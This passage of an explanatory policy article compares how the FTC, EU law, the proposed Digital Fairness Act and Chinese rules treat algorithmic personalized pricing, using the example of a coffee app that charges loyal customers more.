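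To compare these rules, suppose a shopping app has learned that one customer orders the same coffee every week and never checks other shops. It quotes that customer $12 a bag and a new customer $9 at the same time.

### What the FTC has asked companies

In July 2024, the FTC ordered eight companies that supply pricing tools and advice, including Mastercard and McKinsey, to explain how their products use personal data such as location, credit history and browsing. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the agency's chair, thought personalized pricing might be legal but was still worth studying. *FTC announces inquiry into surveillance pricing*, a law-firm article, quotes him as writing that consumers "may well see personalized pricing as unfair or even manipulative".

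FTC staff published their first findings in January 2025, days before the change of administration. They reported that the suppliers had at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing shops. Much of the report describes what the tools can do through invented examples, because the FTC has to protect the companies' confidential information. In one example, software infers that a shopper is a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of search results. This resembles the steering by personal agents.

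The findings show that many sellers use such suppliers, but not how often customers paid more as a result. Staff also warned that the tools could disadvantage groups that already face discrimination, and that rivals using the same data and algorithms might compete less. Ferguson and fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented from the decision to publish, according to a second law-firm article, *FTC releases initial findings on surveillance pricing study*.

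In October 2026, under Ferguson, the FTC turned to companies that set prices themselves. It sent orders to Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). Each company has 45 days from receiving its order to answer, so the first answers are due around mid-December. The FTC is using a power that lets it study a market without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

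The agency asked about loyalty programs as well as personal data, so the answers may show whether any of the nine treats regular customers like the coffee buyer. It also asked how ride-hailing and delivery companies set workers' pay. Ferguson said consumers deserve to know if companies work out the most a customer will pay and the least a worker will accept (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). Companies could infer that minimum from the jobs a driver accepts and refuses, much as they can infer a shopper's maximum from purchases.

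### When silence counts as deception

The FTC proposed its policy statement on August 19, 2026, and had apparently not issued a final version by early December. The proposal is based on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive or unfair business practices, with a separate test for each.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their decision. The FTC argues that people who open a product page reasonably expect to see the same price as anyone else at that moment. If the app displays $12 without comment, the loyal customer will assume that everyone pays $12. That mistake affects their decision because a customer who knew otherwise could browse privately, try another shop or decide not to buy.

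To avoid misleading people, a seller should clearly disclose three things:

- that the price is personalized
- the basis for personalizing it, such as an estimate of what the customer would pay
- the types of data behind it, such as past purchases

The FTC's example of an adequate disclosure almost exactly fits the coffee app. A seller could tell customers that it based the price on their estimated willingness to pay, which it worked out from earlier purchases through the same account. This would probably be enough if it were accurate and complete. Calling the price "specially selected" would not be enough, because that leaves out the reason for the price.

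A vague disclosure could especially mislead loyal customers, who may expect a reward. The FTC describes a shopper who thinks a price is a discount for past purchases when it is an increase based on income or on purchases from other companies. Disclosing only that the price was personalized would not correct this mistake.

A practice is unfair, regardless of what consumers expect, if it causes substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC reasons that a higher price can be a substantial injury, and that consumers cannot avoid that injury if the seller hides how it set the price. Any benefits of personalized pricing do not justify the secrecy, because the seller could achieve them without it.

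The FTC compares its approach to US credit law. A lender that charges someone more because of a credit report must tell the borrower, who can then check the report and correct mistakes. Similarly, a shopper who learns that a price depends on household data could point out that the data describe a previous tenant. The FTC also says that a company may break the law if it uses personal data for pricing without checking that people consented to that use.

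The statement would not bind anyone, even in final form. In each case, the FTC would still have to prove that a company had broken an existing law.

### Whether telling people is enough

The retailers who sued over New York's label complained that it makes a discount look like a surcharge. The FTC's approach would partly address this problem, because a seller would explain how it chose the price and could add that the price was lower than usual. But a full explanation is longer than New York's single sentence, and shoppers may be less likely to read it.

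Sellers may also find it hard to explain a price that a learning agent chose from hundreds of inputs, but the FTC asks only for the basis for the price and the types of data used. ZipRecruiter's model had 133 input variables, yet the company could have told employers in one sentence that it used their answers on the registration form to estimate what they would pay.

The case for disclosure could weaken as personalized pricing spreads. The FTC accepts that in some markets, such as insurance and credit, people already expect prices to depend on the buyer. If most shopping apps personalized their prices and everybody knew it, a price without a notice would no longer mislead a reasonable shopper. The FTC could still use the unfairness test, because the loyal customer can know that prices vary without knowing whether $12 is high or what to do about it.

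Critics who think disclosure is too weak can point to the FTC's own examples. In one, a ride-hailing company charges more for a trip to hospital because its data suggest a life-threatening emergency. In another, a delivery company charges more to people who probably cannot leave home. In a third, a ride-hailing company charges more to people without a rival's app on their phone. Those people could install another app after reading a disclosure, but the patient on the way to hospital could do little with the information.

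The FTC has not decided whether a personalized price can be unfair even when it is fully disclosed. Under the agency's test, the hospital surcharge would probably be unfair, because the patient still could not reasonably avoid it. If the FTC took that view, it would be banning some personalized prices case by case, which Section 5 allows even though the agency has no power to impose a general ban.

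Disclosure may not stop the coffee app either. Suppose 100 loyal customers would each pay $12 if they didn't know about the lower price, and the coffee costs the app nothing. The table shows what the app would earn from them after a disclosure, depending on how they react.

| Reaction to the disclosure | Revenue from 100 loyal customers |
|---|---|
| Everyone still pays $12 | $1,200 |
| 20 open a new account and pay $9 | $1,140 |
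| 20 stop buying | $960 |
| 30 stop buying | $840 |

If the app charged everyone $9, it would earn $900 from these customers. Charging loyal customers $12 is more profitable as long as fewer than a quarter of them leave. If customers only switch to the new-customer price, the app earns at least as much as it would at a uniform $9, even if all of them switch. If the customers who leave also stop buying other products, fewer departures would be enough to make the $12 price less profitable. Laboratory evidence that sellers personalize less when customers can compare prices may not apply here, because a disclosure under the FTC's proposal need not include anyone else's price.

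The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can fine companies that break a formal rule. Some consumer advocates had therefore asked it to write a disclosure rule.

### Europe's short notice

The European Union has had a disclosure requirement since May 28, 2022, when member states began to apply Directive 2019/2161. An online seller that uses automated decision-making to personalize a price must say so before the consumer buys. The directive requires only the first of the three items on the FTC's list. The coffee app would have to tell the loyal customer that the price was personalized this way, but not explain the basis, list the types of data or reveal whether the price was higher than usual.

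The directive's preamble excludes dynamic pricing that responds to demand without using information about the buyer. The requirement also does not apply to ordinary purchases in a shop or to most passenger transport. An airline or ride-hailing company that personalized fares would therefore not have to give this notice, although those industries have drawn some of the loudest complaints in the United States.

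The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds limits on how the app gets and uses its data. The app needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use someone's purchase history for pricing, and the customer can ask for a copy of the data. The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In those cases, the person can ask for an explanation, and the EU's highest court ruled in February 2025 that the explanation must be clear enough to show how the company used their data.

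An extra $3 for coffee is probably not a significant effect. Guidance from European data-protection authorities gives the more serious example of prices so high that they effectively stop a person from buying something. The right to an explanation is therefore strongest for people who are priced out and weakest for loyal customers who pay slightly too much every week, even if the loyal customers lose more money in total.

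There is little evidence on how well sellers comply. In a 2018 study commissioned by the European Commission, mystery shoppers visited 160 shopping sites in eight countries. Prices for the same product differed in about 6% of comparisons, with a median difference below 2%. About three fifths of the sites personalized the selection or order of offers. But the study predates the disclosure requirement, and mystery shoppers cannot easily imitate a loyal customer's years of purchases.

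In two later cases, companies personalized prices without properly telling people. In 2022, the Dutch consumer authority announced that the shopping platform Wish had stopped the practice after the authority intervened. In March 2024, the European Commission announced that the dating app Tinder had agreed to tell users when software personalized their discounts and why they were getting one, for instance because they had shown no interest in paying the standard price. Explaining the reason goes further than the directive requires, and a loyal subscriber who read the explanation would learn that people who hesitate pay less.

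Both practices came to light through investigations rather than notices to shoppers. A shopper who sees no notice can't tell whether the seller charges everyone the same or is breaking the law.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission published its proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on November 11, 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, still have to agree on a text. The proposal covers much more than prices, including addictive design, influencers and manipulative websites.

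Article 13 would ban personalized pricing based on profiling if it is reasonably likely to cause harm and the seller knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. The seller would not have to collect more personal data to find out, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). This protects privacy, since a shop would otherwise need to investigate its customers' health or misfortunes, but it also gives sellers a reason to avoid learning whether a customer is a minor or vulnerable.

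The condition is hard to apply to learning agents. Suppose an agent learns that people who order medicine at 3 a.m. and type slowly will pay more. Many of them may be ill or exhausted, but the agent has learned only that they rarely buy less when prices rise. Its managers could say they did not know that any of these customers were vulnerable. A regulator would have to argue that the agent's data gave the company that knowledge, and the outcome would depend on how courts interpret the condition.

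The proposal would also describe vulnerability in terms of disability, age, credulity or a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgement. This could cover a grieving person booking a flight to a funeral, but probably not a rider with a nearly empty phone battery, who has few other ways to get home and whose judgement is unimpaired.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that anyone can become vulnerable online, for example through money worries, tiredness or loneliness, and that companies can detect this and adapt. Domínguez de Olazábal also objects that the proposal often leaves people to protect themselves from practices that companies design and test. This criticism applies less to Article 13, which is a ban rather than an opt-out, but the article would give no new protection to an ordinary adult who always buys the same coffee.

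The proposed law would strengthen enforcement by letting the European Commission itself investigate some violations that affect many countries and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. Three retail associations want legislators to focus on enforcement and real gaps in the law, without adding unnecessary burdens for businesses that already comply, according to EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

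Consumer groups are more positive. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) supported the plan in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), the day before the plan was published. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the legal scholars Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether the proposal would protect people well from personalized prices.

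### China's ban on unreasonable differences

In China, the coffee app's behaviour is widely known as *dashuju shashu*, which roughly means using big data to fleece regular customers. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires companies that use personal information for automated decisions to make those decisions transparent and fair. It also prohibits unreasonable differences in price or other terms, even when the company discloses them.

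Rules on recommendation algorithms followed in March 2022. They forbid companies from using algorithms to charge consumers unreasonably different prices based on their preferences or buying habits. Companies must also let users turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics. If the $12 price depends on the loyal customer's weekly orders, it is based on a buying habit, one of the factors listed in the rules.

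Two newer sets of Chinese rules focus on secrecy. Since July 2024, sellers have been barred from charging different prices for the same product on the same terms without consumers' knowledge. In December 2025, three government agencies issued platform pricing rules that took effect in April 2026. Those rules apply the same idea to platforms that secretly use data about customers' habits or about what they are willing and able to pay. An app that disclosed its pricing might satisfy these newer rules and still violate Article 24.

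The main uncertainty is which differences are unreasonable. Article 24 doesn't list acceptable reasons, but China's antitrust regulator gave some clues in its 2021 guidelines for dominant platforms. The guidelines allow offers for new users within a reasonable period, and random differences under fair and non-discriminatory rules. By analogy, the coffee app could defend a $9 welcome offer that every new customer gets once. It would have more trouble defending a $12 price that it chose because its software predicted that the loyal customer wouldn't leave. As in New York, regulators would first have to decide whether $9 is a discount or $12 is a surcharge. Random price tests like Instacart's might also be acceptable.

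Enforcement has relied heavily on campaigns. In November 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies told platforms to check their own algorithms and warned them not to charge different prices for the same product based on age, occupation or spending. Authorities have publicized few penalties for personalized prices alone, so it is hard to know how strictly they interpret the ban or how many companies have changed their prices.

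### What the loyal customer could prove

The table applies each set of rules to the coffee app, assuming that its software raised the loyal customer's price.

| Rules | What the app must disclose | What is forbidden | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC's proposed policy | That the price is personalized, on what basis and from which types of data | Misleading customers or hiding the practice; the FTC has not decided about fully disclosed prices | The FTC must prove a violation, and customers cannot sue under Section 5 |
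| Current EU rules | That automated decision-making personalized the price | No general ban, but the app needs a legal basis for using the data | The app must prove that it gave any notice it owed |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | Article 13 concerns a ban, not a notice | Harmful personalized prices for people the app knows are minors or vulnerable | A regulator would probably have to show what the app knew |
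| Chinese rules | Enough to make the automated decision transparent | Unreasonable price differences, even if disclosed | The customer must usually show a difference; the app must show that it was not at fault for any harm |

The loyal customer first has to find out about the $9 price. Logging out might reveal it, and a shopping agent could check this way before every purchase if the app allowed it. But screenshots of both prices can prove only that they differed, not why they did.

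A customer in Changsha, China, sued the delivery platform Meituan after paying about one yuan more for delivery than another user who had ordered from the same restaurant. The customer lost because the orders were minutes apart and Meituan said its fees changed with demand.

In the other case, a top-tier member of the travel platform Ctrip paid 2,889 yuan for a hotel room, then learned from the hotel's bill that the hotel's own price was only 1,377.63 yuan. In 2021, a court in Shaoxing ordered Ctrip to refund the rest of the difference and pay damages of three times the difference. The court relied on Ctrip's false price and its broken promise of a member discount, although people often cite the case as a victory against *shashu*. The customer did not have to show how an algorithm had used personal data.

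Most overcharged customers will have no hotel bill or broken promise to use as evidence, so they need the company's records. In Europe, sellers must prove that they gave consumers the information the law requires. That may not help the coffee buyer much if the company behind the app insists that it never personalized the price and so had nothing to disclose. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposes that businesses have to prove compliance once consumers signal possible misconduct. Under such a rule, two screenshots taken at the same moment might be enough to make the company explain the $3 difference.

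An honest company could answer many of these complaints cheaply if it logged the inputs to every price and kept old versions of its software. It would need the old versions because a learning agent may have changed by the time a customer complains. Without the version that quoted a customer $12 for coffee, nobody can repeat the quote with the purchase history removed to see whether the price changes. Chinese law requires companies to assess the risks of automated decisions in advance and keep the assessment for at least three years, but a general assessment cannot show why one customer paid a particular price.
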